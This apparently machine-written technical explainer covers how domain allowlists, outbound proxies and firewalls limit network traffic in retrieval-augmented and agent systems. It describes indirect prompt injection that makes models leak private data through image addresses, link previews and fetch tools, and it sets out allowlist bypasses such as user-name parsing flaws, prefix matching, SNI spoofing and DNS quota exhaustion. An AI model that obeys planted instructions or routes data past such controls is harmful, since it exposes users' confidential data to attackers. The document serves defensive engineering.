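# Domain allowlists and outbound proxies in retrieval-augmented language model systems

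## Where does a retrieval-augmented system contact the network, and what can go wrong there?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model documents fetched for each question, so that it can answer from them as well as from what it learned in training. Companies use RAG to let an assistant answer from their manuals, contracts and email, and search products use it to answer from the web. Every fetch is also network traffic, which can give the model text written by a stranger or send private data to a stranger's server.

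Operators can apply three controls to this traffic, all older than language models. A domain allowlist is a list of the only domains a system may contact. An outbound proxy is a server that all requests leaving a system must pass through, and it can refuse them. A content type check inspects the label, such as text/html or application/pdf, that a server gives to the data it returns. How much these controls can achieve depends on where a RAG system contacts the network, and it does so at more points than retrieval alone.

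### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system had a retriever that finds passages and a generator that writes the answer. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The retriever turned each question into a vector too, then picked the chunks whose vectors had the largest inner product with it (the sum of the products of matching entries). The generator received the question and a retrieved chunk as a single text. On Natural Questions, a standard test of factual question answering, the system gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a far larger model that had no documents to consult.

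The retriever's score measures only how closely a passage matches the question, regardless of who wrote the passage or whether it is true. In 2020 this hardly mattered for security, because the system answered from a frozen copy of one encyclopedia and did not need to contact an outside server to do so.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the route from source to answer into six stages: the external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, assembly of the selected passages into a prompt, generation, and delivery of the response. Suppose an employee asks a company assistant what delivery terms a supplier offers. The night before, a program copied the supplier's web pages and the company's own contracts into the corpus, the stored documents that a RAG system searches. The retriever selects a handful of passages, and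 other software pastes them into the prompt next to the question. The model writes two paragraphs with a link to the supplier's site, and the employee's browser displays them.

### Three points of contact

A loader fetches or opens a document and turns it into text for the corpus or the model. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026), which analyzes 43 publications on RAG security, separates loading from indexing, though engineers tend to treat the first as part of the second. The paper separates them because acquiring documents straddles the boundary between the system and the outside world, while the later steps of cleaning and indexing are internal. An attacker may have written a document that the loader brings in, and because the document stays in storage, it can affect an answer to a different person days later.

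Many assistants also have a fetch tool, which lets the model request a web address while it is answering. The model cannot open a connection itself, so it outputs a structured request and pauses. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt before the model continues. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which the model does not decide whether to fetch. Some assistants automatically fetch any address that appears in a conversation and insert the page's title, description and text into the prompt. The user may not have asked for any of this, and page descriptions are usually invisible to human readers.

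The remaining network requests occur when a program displays the model's finished answer. If the formatted text refers to an image, the browser fetches it. If the answer contains a link and appears in a messaging app, the app may fetch the linked page to show a title and thumbnail. Developers can easily overlook these requests because the retrieval software does not make them and they often come from a machine that the operator of the RAG system does not run.

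| Point of contact | When it happens | Machine that sends the request | What determines the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | Usually before anyone asks a question | The operator's server | The operator's list of sources, or links found in them |
| Fetch tool | While the model is answering | The operator's server | The model's output, or an address in the conversation |
| Browser or messaging app | When the answer appears | The user's device or the messaging company's server | The text of the model's answer |

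### What a web address carries

In the made-up address `https://library.example/catalog/search?topic=tides&year=2026`, the scheme, `https`, specifies the protocol. The host, `library.example`, identifies the server to contact, and the path, `/catalog/search`, identifies a resource on that server. Everything after the question mark is the query, which here has two parameters, a topic and a year.

To open a web address, a program finds the host on the network, connects to it and sends it the path and the query. Encryption hides both from eavesdroppers, but the host receives them in full. Websites commonly record the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, and whoever runs the host can read those records.

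A request for a page is also a message to the host, and whoever composes the address decides what the message contains. A query can hold a customer number or a password as easily as a topic, and the server receives it even if the page does not exist. A fetch tool can therefore send text to every host it is allowed to contact, which makes it a possible means of exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it. A developer may still regard the tool as read-only because it cannot upload files or send email.

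### Why models follow planted instructions

An outside attacker still has to get the model to write such an address. The usual method is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker without access to the system can leave text where retrieval is likely to find it, such as on a public web page, in a code repository or in an email. They demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant built on GPT-4. When Bing Chat ran in the Edge sidebar and read the page that the user had open, instructions on the page worked even if the user could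 not see them.

The problem persists in better models. *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, November 2026) reports that researchers found a chain of flaws in Meta's Muse that could let a single malicious web page expose a user's private chats.

A language model may follow instructions hidden in a web page because it doesn't separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by comparison with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine processes commands and data differently, and a well-written query keeps them apart whatever the visitor types. A language model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word,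 from all the text before it, including both the operator's instructions and the web page. If a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, a recruitment system built on a language model may carry it out.

Developers can make this less likely by training models to give priority to the operator's instructions, marking retrieved passages as data, or scanning them for suspicious phrases. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, objects to relying on any of these methods. He notes that vendors advertise filters that catch about 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. An attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways and needs only one of them to work. The objection is strong wherever the data is valuable and the attacker can keep trying. Filters are still useful, but an operator should plan for them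 to fail sometimes.

Computer security has long called a program in this position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the case behind the name, which happened in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing data.

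Hardy wrote that "the compiler serves two masters". It held one authority from the system and another from the user, and had no way to indicate which one a given write relied on, so the problem arose even though no line of code was faulty. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. Under this scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

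Lan and colleagues apply the idea to assistants that can fetch pages. The assistant is allowed to use the network and read private text, and a web page without those permissions can get the assistant to misuse them. David C agrees about the likeness but thinks the language model is the worse case. Hardy's compiler could be repaired, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable" because it can't reliably track whose words it is acting on. He therefore advises relying on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs. A domain allowlist is one such safeguard.

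### How a leak happens

In the example of the employee and the supplier, suppose an attacker has posted a comment with hidden instructions on one of the supplier's pages. The supplier is honest and its site is otherwise sound, but Lan and colleagues note that an attacker can place hostile text on a site they don't control through user comments or a compromised advertising network. When the loader copies the page or the fetch tool opens it, the comment enters the prompt, along with the employee's question, the earlier conversation and a passage from a confidential contract.

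The planted instructions direct the model to write an address on the attacker's host with the contract price in the query. The price leaks only when some component requests that address. The fetch tool may do so immediately. If the model writes the address as an image source, the browser requests it as soon as the answer appears. If the model writes it as a link, a messaging app may request it to build a preview. The attacker then reads the price in the server's log. The employee may still receive a good answer about delivery terms, so checking only the visible answer can miss the theft.

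Only an ordinary link without a preview requires the employee to click. Browsers load images automatically when displaying a page, and an image can be a single pixel that nobody notices. Security researchers call an attack that requires no user action "zero-click". Corporate training still commonly advises users not to click on strange links, but this offers no protection against zero-click attacks.

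Willison calls the conditions for this sort of theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A system with all three is open to theft, and removing any one closes the route. In RAG, access to private data is often the whole purpose of the product, and exposure to untrusted content begins once the corpus includes anything an outsider can write, such as incoming email. External communication is the easiest condition to overlook, because even an assistant with no tools can have it if its answers are displayed in a program that loads images. It can also be removed with the least loss of usefulness. An assistant without private data or outside documents is of little use to the employee in the example, but one that cannot load images from unknown hosts is almost as useful as before.

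Vendors seem to have reached the same view. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which researchers found this weakness in a product, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. He reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out of the system, which left the model as open to planted instructions as before.

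The trifecta explains only data theft, but controls on network traffic also address other dangers. A loader or fetch tool usually runs inside the operator's network, so an attacker who influences the address it requests can aim it at an internal service that is unreachable from outside. This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Hostile or false content can also enter the system, such as planted instructions or a falsehood that the retriever selects and the model repeats. A repeated falsehood does damage even if the system holds no secrets and cannot send anything out.

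Research on this last danger covers attacks more than defenses. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 studies that mainly present attacks concern content planted before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 studies that mainly present defenses propose ones that act at that stage, for example by checking where documents come from.

### The image leaks of 2023

Image loading was the first of these exits to attract attention. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*, Johann Rehberger and Roman Samoilenko independently discovered in the spring of 2023 that ChatGPT would display images from addresses shaped by planted instructions. Samoilenko's version, which Willison (2023) described that April, used a one-pixel image. A website added the instructions to whatever text a visitor copied, and the visitor pasted them into ChatGPT without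 noticing.

Rehberger found the same weakness in Bing Chat, where the user did not have to paste anything. *Bing Chat* (2023), a post on his security blog Embrace The Red, reports that a comment or advertisement on the open page could take over the conversation. In his demonstration, the assistant behaved normally for two more turns, then produced an image reference whose address contained an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, along with a secret from further down the page. Microsoft's software had treated the image address as harmless formatting, which is reasonable when a person has chosen the image but unsafe when a model composes the address after reading a stranger's text.

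Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on April 8, 2023. His original account dates the fix to June 15, the day Microsoft notified him, but his later Embrace The Red post, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* (2026), dates it to May 2023. As far as he could tell from outside, the fix was a Content Security Policy (CSP), which a server sends with a web page to list the domains from which the browser may load images, scripts and other resources. The new policy allowed images from four Bing hosts. His attack stopped working, though he said Microsoft might have made other changes too.

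This was in effect a domain allowlist enforced by the browser. It did not prevent the injection, but it blocked the route used to send data out. The protection fails if any host on the list can pass data on. *EchoLeak* (2025) documented an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that sent data out through a permitted Microsoft domain.

Other companies were slower or chose different repairs. Anthropic fixed the same vulnerability in its Claude assistant, as Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. OpenAI learned of the problem on April 9, 2023, and first answered "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. In December, it changed ChatGPT's web page to check with a separate service whether each image was safe to show. Willison (2023) thought this a bit odd, since OpenAI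 could have blocked all images from outside domains. The criteria for the check were not public. Rehberger later found ways around it and discovered that the macOS and iOS apps did not apply it at all. A control that each client program must apply for itself will tend to have gaps of this sort.

### Link previews in messaging apps

Link previews had security and privacy problems before language models were connected to chat channels. MacRumors' *Link Previews in Popular Messaging Apps May Lead to Security Vulnerabilities* (2020) reported that the researchers Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk had shown that previews in popular messaging apps could reveal users' network addresses, expose links from encrypted chats and download large files without consent. A person chose those links, but when an assistant writes messages in the channel, planted instructions can shape the link, which the preview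 feature will then request.

Rehberger described the combination in 2024 in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, published on Embrace The Red. The workplace messaging service Slack uses "unfurling" to mean fetching a link to preview its contents, which it does by default for messages from both users and apps. Slack's servers send the request. An app developer can turn unfurling off in each message the app posts, using one setting for links and another for media.

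*Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, published in early 2026 by the security company PromptArmor, found that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people operate through chat, was exposed in its standard configuration on Telegram. The agent only had to reply with a link containing private data, and Telegram's preview sent the data to the attacker's server. PromptArmor also set up a website where anyone could test a pairing of agent and app. Its logs recorded preview requests that carried data such as a name and an API key, a credential that gives a program access to a service. *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* (Apostol, 2026) lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio among the platforms at risk. Volunteers chose what to test on PromptArmor's site, so the results show that particular pairings leak, but not how many deployments do.

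In a related case from May 2026, Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, could message its own user without asking for approval, presumably because a message to oneself looks safe. Willison (2026) explains that these messages were unsafe because they could contain images from external sites, which loaded when the user opened the message. In the attack described in PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the planted instructions were in a file that the user had uploaded to extend the agent's abilities. When the user asked for a recap of the week's work, the agent collected download links for the user's files and put them in image addresses. Anyone who received a link could download the whole file without a further login, so the short length of a query did not effectively limit how much data could leave. Blocking external images in any message that the agent writes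 would close this route.

In OpenClaw, the fix is one line in a configuration file that turns off Telegram's previews. PromptArmor says that messaging companies should let developers control previews, ideally channel by channel, and that agent developers should use those controls or pass the choice on to their users. Until they do, an operator who connects a RAG assistant to a chat channel has to look up that app's preview setting, because the messaging company's servers may make the request, in which case it never crosses the operator's own network.

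## How does a domain allowlist decide whether an address is permitted?

A domain allowlist permits an address if its host matches an entry on the list. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found widely used AI software that mistook another part of an address for the host, or compared host names as if they were ordinary text.

A host name consists of labels separated by dots, and control over names is assigned from right to left. Whoever registers `library.example` controls every name that ends in `.library.example` and can create any number of them. They do not control `library.example.visitor.example`, which begins with the same text but belongs to the owner of `visitor.example`. A reliable allowlist check therefore compares names one whole label at a time, starting from the right.

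### The decision, step by step

Before each request, the software should do the following:

1. Parse the address into its scheme, user name, host, port and path, with the same parser that the fetching program uses. Refuse the address if the parser reports an error.
2. Reduce the host to a standard form.
3. Compare the host with each entry on the list, label by label from the right.
4. Check that the scheme and port are allowed, which usually means `https` and its standard port, 443.
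5. Permit the request if an entry matches and the scheme and port are allowed. Refuse it in every other case.

The allowlist check and the fetching program must use the same parser because programs read unusual addresses differently. Otherwise, the check could approve one host while the fetching program connects to another that may not be on the list.

The standard form is necessary because one host can be written in several ways. Capital letters make no difference in a domain name, and a dot at the end only marks the name as complete. OpenAI's *Permissions*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, says that Codex trims the entries on its list, puts them in lower case and removes a final dot. The requested host needs the same treatment. Names with letters outside the basic Latin alphabet should be converted to the encoded form that the domain name system uses, which begins with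 `xn--`. Some programs also accept several notations for a numeric address, so the check should convert them all to one.

An allowlist entry can match a host in three ways. Exact matching requires the host to be identical to the entry. Subdomain matching requires the host to end with all of the entry's labels, so `library.example` covers itself and all its subdomains. A wildcard entry such as `*.library.example` usually requires at least one more label before `library.example`, so it covers `maps.library.example` but not `library.example` itself.

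Scheme and port matter because checking the host alone can permit connections the operator did not intend. Anyone along the route can read or alter a page sent over unencrypted `http`, and a different port can lead to a different program on the same machine. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of its guide to the web fetch tool, lists an error for any scheme other than HTTP or HTTPS.

A domain allowlist usually doesn't check the path or query, which can carry private data out. Each check covers only one address, so the target of a redirect needs its own check.

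### Ten addresses and one list

Suppose a list has two entries: `library.example` with subdomain matching, and `data.partner.example` with exact matching. Both allow only `https` on port 443.

| Address | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| `https://maps.library.example/tides` | Permitted | Comparison: the last two labels agree, and the entry covers subdomains |
| `https://LIBRARY.example./catalog` | Permitted | Standard form: lower case and no final dot give `library.example` |
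| `https://old.data.partner.example/` | Refused | Comparison: the entry is exact, and the host has an extra label |
| `https://library.example.visitor.example/` | Refused | Comparison: the second label from the right is `visitor` |
| `https://oldlibrary.example/` | Refused | Comparison: `oldlibrary` and `library` are different labels |
| `https://library.example@visitor.example/` | Refused | Parsing: the text before the @ sign is a user name, and the host is `visitor.example` |
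| `https://192.0.2.10/catalog` | Refused | Comparison: no entry lists this number |
| `https://librаry.example/` (with a Cyrillic а) | Refused | Standard form: the encoded name begins with `xn--` and matches no entry |
| `http://library.example/catalog` | Refused | Scheme: the connection is unencrypted |
| `https://library.example:8443/` | Refused | Port: the entry allows only 443 |

The check refuses the numeric address even if it belongs to the library's own server, so an operator who needs such an address has to list it. Docker's *Fetch Tool*, which documents a tool that opens web pages for AI agents, describes this rule. A numeric entry matches only that exact address, though an operator can also list a range.

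Simpler tests would let two of the refused hosts through. Checking only that the host starts with `library.example` would accept `library.example.visitor.example`, and checking only that it ends with `library.example` would accept `oldlibrary.example`. Including the dot before the entry fixes the "ends with" test, but the "starts with" test checks the wrong end of the name.

### A user name mistaken for the host

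Browser-use is an open-source library that lets a language model operate a web browser. Its `allowed_domains` setting was meant to confine the model to chosen sites. In a manual review of the code, researchers at ARIMLABS.AI found that an address could get around it, and the flaw became CVE-2025-47241. (CVE numbers are the standard identifiers for publicly known security flaws.)

OSV's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, reproduces the faulty function. It used Python's standard parser to extract the part of the address that holds the host, which can also contain a user name and password before the host and a port after it. The function removed the port by cutting the text at the first colon, but a colon also separates a user name from a password. If an address had a permitted domain as its user name, followed by a password, the function checked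 only that domain and approved the address, while the browser connected to the host after the password.

The check used a sound rule, accepting a host only if it equaled an allowlist entry or ended with a dot followed by the entry, but applied it to text that could also include a user name, password or port. Python's parser also supplies the host alone, and reading that field avoids the mistake. A stricter check would refuse all addresses that include a user name, since a RAG system seldom has a good reason to open them.

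The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.45. According to OSV, it had affected everyone who relied on the setting for security, and it could expose services on the agent's machine and internal network. GitHub rated it 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists 4.0, or medium. The damage such a flaw can do depends on what else protects the services behind the filter, so a single score is a poor guide for any one operator.

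### Trusted names read from the wrong end

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a list of trusted domains, such as `docs.python.org`, that it could contact without asking the user. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) explains that Claude Code checked addresses against this list with a "starts with" comparison. An attacker could therefore have registered a domain and put a trusted name in front of it as a subdomain, and Claude Code would have sent requests there automatically.

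The flaw, CVE-2026-24052, could have let planted instructions send private data to the attacker's server without prompting the user. A researcher reported it through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111. Users with automatic updates already had the fix when the advisory appeared on February 3, 2026. *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists GitHub's severity score of 7.1 (high). Neither the entry nor the advisory mentions an actual theft.

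Eight days later, an advisory described the same mistake in `RecursiveUrlLoader`, part of LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models. The loader collects pages by following links from a starting address, and an option that is on by default should keep it on the starting site. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26019* (2026) reports that this option also relied on a "starts with" comparison. Someone who controlled part of a crawled page could add a link to a host whose name began the same way, and the loader would follow it off the site. OSV's *CVE-2026-26019* (2026) rates the severity as 4.1 (medium) and lists version 1.1.14 as the fix.

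In both products, the fix is to parse the address and compare hosts. An operator can test for the mistake without reading code by requesting a few addresses like those in the table from a test server and checking which get through.

### What an entry covers

The same allowlist entry can match different addresses in different products, so even correct software can surprise an operator. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, as of November 2026, a bare domain on the web fetch tool's list also covers all subdomains, while an entry for a particular subdomain covers neither the parent domain nor its other subdomains. The domain cannot contain wildcards. The firewall for coding agents described in GitHub's *Network Permissions* also extends a bare domain to its subdomains, but it accepts wildcards. In Codex, a bare domain covers only that host.

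| Software | What `library.example` covers | What `*.library.example` covers |
|---|---|---|
| Web fetch tool (Anthropic) | The domain and its subdomains | Nothing, because the entry is invalid |
| Codex (OpenAI) | That host only | Subdomains only |
| Agent firewall (GitHub) | The domain and its subdomains | Subdomains, such as `maps.library.example` |

In GitHub's firewall, a bare domain such as `library.example` also covers its subdomains, but in Codex an operator must write `**.library.example` to cover both. If someone copies a list of bare domains from GitHub's firewall into Codex, Codex blocks the subdomains and users soon complain. If someone copies such a list from Codex into GitHub's firewall, the firewall allows every subdomain, and probably nobody notices. This is dangerous where a company lets its customers create their own subdomains.

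Tools also differ in how they handle paths. In Anthropic's web search tool, an entry such as `example.com/blog` matches the pages beneath that path, and the path may contain a wildcard. The web fetch tool compares only the domain, so an entry that includes a path never matches, although Anthropic's guide to the tool from early 2026 listed paths as supported. On an allowlist, such an entry permits nothing, and the operator will find out at the first refused fetch. On a list of blocked domains, it blocks nothing, so the page the operator wanted to exclude remains available.

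Software can catch some of these errors early. Anthropic's service rejects a request whose list contains a malformed domain, and Docker's tool rejects misplaced wildcards when it loads its configuration. Rejecting an invalid entry is better than accepting it and silently ignoring it.

### Look-alike letters

Homographs are names that look the same but contain different characters. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Server tools* warned that they can bypass domain filters and gave the example of `amazon.com` written with a Cyrillic а.

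A correct comparison of standard forms distinguishes look-alike letters because they have different codes, but the steps around the comparison can still go wrong. An operator may copy a look-alike name from an email or web page into the list, which then permits the impostor and blocks the real site. Programs may also convert unusual characters differently, so the fetching program may contact a different name from the one that passed the check. People who approve addresses by eye do not have this protection, and models can also mistake look-alike hosts for real ones.

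Anthropic advised operators to use only ASCII (the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and symbols) in their lists where possible, to test their filters with look-alike names, and to audit the lists regularly for suspicious characters. The ASCII rule is the most useful because software can enforce it when someone saves the list. Operators can still include sites with names in Cyrillic, Arabic or Chinese by entering the encoded `xn--` form, although colleagues will find it harder to recognize.

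### What happens when no entry matches

An allowlist protects a system only if the software refuses everything else. In Codex, a list with no allowed domains blocks all domain requests. In Browser-use, however, the function with the colon mistake approved every address if the list was empty. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which restricts what an agent's commands can reach, had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-66479. The write-up *allowedDomains* reports that an empty list was documented as blocking all network access, but the code allowed all of it. The code treated an empty list as though the operator had never set one. The fix is to distinguish an empty list from a missing one, and the safest choice is to refuse requests in both cases.

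Some settings that look like allowlists only remove a permission prompt. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Desktop, in the version for companies that reach its models through another provider, describes a single list of allowed hosts that works differently across the app. In Cowork and Chat, the app normally refuses to fetch from any host that is not on the list. In Code sessions, the list approves fetches from the hosts on it but does not block fetches from others. New Code sessions start in a mode in which the agent fetches from unlisted hosts without asking.

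A blocklist permits every domain except those it names. If an allowlist omits a useful site, someone gets an error and can ask the operator to add it, but if a blocklist omits a hostile site, the request succeeds and nobody has a reason to investigate. An attacker can also create such a gap at any time, because registering a new domain is cheap and the blocklist will not yet include it.

If the software doesn't remove the final dot from an address, an allowlist may refuse a good site and a blocklist may let a bad one through. Docker gives this as its reason for removing the dot. Mistakes that make the software match too many addresses, such as the "starts with" comparison, are dangerous mainly on allowlists, because on a blocklist they would only block extra sites.

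Allowlists also weaken with use, because each refusal interrupts somebody's work and the quickest fix is a broader entry. Codex accepts a single asterisk as an entry that allows every domain. Its denied entries override its allowed ones, so an asterisk with a few denials is a blocklist. A better use of this rule is to make exceptions, such as allowing a company's domain but denying the subdomain where outsiders upload files. Anthropic's web tools and Docker's fetch tool don't support this because they accept either an allowlist or a blocklist, but not both.

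A blocklist still helps when a system has to read sites that nobody could list in advance. Before a fetch in a Code session, Claude Code checks the domain against a blocklist on an Anthropic server, and it refuses to fetch the page if it cannot complete the lookup. This blocks known hostile domains, but it also reveals to Anthropic which hosts the agent is trying to reach. Operators can turn the lookup off.

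### Separate lists for reading and sending

Anthropic's early 2026 guide suggested that developers worried about exfiltration limit the web fetch tool to "known safe domains". A domain can be safe to read from but unsafe to send data to. An operator should ask who can write the text the model will read on a site before adding it as a source, and who can see the data the site receives before allowing any to go there.

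An address's suitability for receiving data often differs from its suitability as a source. A company's customer support system is an appropriate place to send a customer's details, but strangers write the messages in it, so the model should treat them with suspicion. A public site that hosts other people's files may be a useful source, but a request to it can reveal something to the file's owner. Claude Code had approved all of `huggingface.co`, where anyone can publish models and data, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes how the site's download counts could carry information to an attacker.

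Some software distinguishes reading from sending by HTTP method, the part of a request that specifies the action. GET retrieves a page, while POST usually submits data. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, operators of Codex in the cloud can combine a domain allowlist with a limit to GET and two similar methods, HEAD and OPTIONS. This prevents ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still carry private data in its path or query. The limit therefore helps against large transfers and unwanted changes to a website, but is much weaker against the theft of small pieces of data such as a password or a contract price.

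Giving each program its own allowlist is more effective. A loader that runs before anyone asks a question and has no access to private documents has little to leak, so its list can be fairly broad. A fetch tool that runs while the model has a confidential contract in its prompt needs a shorter list, limited to hosts the operator would trust with the contract's contents. Any tool that can upload files or log in to other services needs a separate list.

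In Claude Desktop, the Web Fetch tool lets the model supply only an address, without login details or a request body. In Cowork, the agent can also run shell commands, which can upload files, and the same list of allowed hosts governs both. Anthropic warns that if the list includes a host that many organizations share, such as a cloud provider's, a command can log in there with an outsider's account and send data to it. An operator who adds such a host so that the agent can read one page therefore also allows shell commands to upload files there.

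## How does an outbound proxy enforce the list, and which traffic does it miss?

Even a correct host name check can't stop a program from connecting if the program never runs the check. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks invoices and needs only two outside services. If someone adds a helper library that follows web addresses on its own, a check inside the agent's usual HTTP code never runs for those requests. An outbound proxy applies the list at a point that all of the agent's traffic has to cross.

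### Why the check must sit outside the agent

The prompt is the weakest place to put the allowlist, because planted instructions can override the operator's. A check in the fetch tool's code is much better, since text on a web page can't change it, but it covers only that tool. If the assistant can also run code, the model can write a program that opens its own connection, install a package that does so, or edit the file that contains the check. Gupta calls any restriction inside the agent "a request" in *Your AI Agent Has an Unsupervised Internet Connection* (2026). The check should run in a separate process whose files and settings the agent cannot change.

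Programs usually find a proxy through environment variables, which are settings a program receives at startup. For example, `HTTPS_PROXY` holds the proxy's address for encrypted requests. Many network libraries read this variable, but any program can ignore it, including code written by the model. The operator therefore also needs a firewall or an isolated network that blocks every route except the one to the proxy.

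Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands works this way, according to Anthropic. On Linux, the commands run in a separate network namespace, an environment with no connection to the machine's real network. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Tools that read the proxy environment variables, such as `curl` and `npm`, work once their host is on the list. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore the variables and try to connect directly, which the sandbox blocks even if the host is on the list.

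### An encrypted request through a forward proxy

Suppose a fetch tool wants to open `https://maps.library.example/tides?day=4`, and the list permits `library.example` and its subdomains. With a forward proxy, the usual kind for outbound traffic, the request goes as follows:

1. The tool connects to the proxy and sends a CONNECT request, which contains the host and port, `maps.library.example:443`, in readable form.
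2. The proxy compares them with the list. If they don't match, it returns an error and opens no outside connection.
3. If they match, the proxy looks up the host's numeric address, connects to it and reports success.
4. The tool and the website set up encryption through this connection, in an exchange called the TLS handshake. The tool checks the certificate that the website presents as proof of its name.
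5. The tool sends the path and query in encrypted form. The proxy copies the encrypted bytes in both directions until one side closes the connection.

The proxy can record the host, the port, the time and the number of bytes. It cannot read the path, the query or the body, so a request with a contract price in its query looks almost the same as a harmless one. The tool sends the whole request to the proxy in readable form only when it uses unencrypted `http`.

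Apache Magpie's *egress-gateway* describes a small proxy of this type for Magpie, an open-source agent framework. The proxy runs on the user's machine, refuses unlisted hosts with a 403 error and does not decrypt traffic. Its default list covers general services such as GitHub, Google's APIs and the Python package index, but not the Apache Software Foundation's hosts. Any entry a user adds applies to everything that uses the same gateway process. Apache projects therefore start a second gateway on another port, with eight extra hosts, that only they use.

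Magpie's tools find the gateway through the proxy variables. The gateway alone cannot stop a program that doesn't use them, so a sandbox around the agent has to block its other routes to the network. The gateway has to run outside that sandbox so it can make outside connections.

### A firewall that reads the server name

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a design that needs no proxy variables. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* explains how to put a firewall in front of AgentCore, its platform for running agents, which includes a hosted browser and a code interpreter. These tools run in a private network without direct internet access, and the network's routing tables send all outbound web traffic through the firewall. A request from the browser then goes through these steps:

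1. The browser looks up the website's numeric address and starts a connection to it.
2. The firewall lets the opening packets through, because they contain only numeric addresses and ports.
3. The browser starts the TLS handshake. Its first message includes the website's name in readable form, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), which helps a server with many sites choose the right certificate.
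4. The firewall compares this name with the list. If it matches, the firewall forwards the traffic, and if not, it drops the packets and the browser eventually gives up.

Like the forward proxy, this firewall can read the host and port but not the path, query or body. If an operator chooses the safer-sounding default of dropping unapproved packets from the start, the handshake never begins and the firewall never receives the hostname, so even permitted sites fail.

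The AWS example allows Wikipedia, Stack Overflow, a few other sites and every host under `amazonaws.com`. AWS warns that the last entry also covers public storage and functions on its cloud, and recommends private connections to its services instead.

### When the visible name is false

A forward proxy looks up the requested name and chooses the IP address itself. With a server-name firewall, the client supplies both the name and the IP address, and the firewall doesn't check that they match. Code written by a model can therefore connect to an attacker's server, put a permitted name in the TLS handshake and skip the certificate check that would reveal the mismatch. AWS acknowledges this risk and suggests adding IP address rules or filtering DNS lookups. A simple fetch tool is less exposed, because planted instructions control only the URL it opens, and its HTTP library takes the server name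 from that URL.

The obvious fix is to look up the claimed name and trust it only if the result includes the address the program is contacting. *Moon MCHN* (Guidi, 2026) describes two flaws in a filter that did this. The Moon MCHN system runs code in virtual machines and filters their connections. Until December 2026, it looked up every claimed name before making any other check. All the machines shared a limit of 32 simultaneous lookups, each lasting up to five seconds. Code in one machine could reach that limit by opening about six connections a second that claimed names whose DNS servers never answered. The filter then refused legitimate connections from the other machines.

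The other flaw involved content delivery networks (CDNs), whose servers can each serve many sites. Suppose the operator had allowed the numeric address of one CDN server and denied a site on the same CDN. If the lookup for that site returned the addresses of other servers, the filter discarded the name as false without checking it against the deny list, then permitted the connection because the numeric address was allowed.

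Version 0.3.1 checks the numeric address first, then compares the claimed name with the deny list without a lookup. It looks up the name only if the name alone would permit the connection. A program that falsely claims a denied name now blocks only itself. Guidi notes that code can still fill the quota if the operator uses an asterisk to permit all names and also denies some by name.

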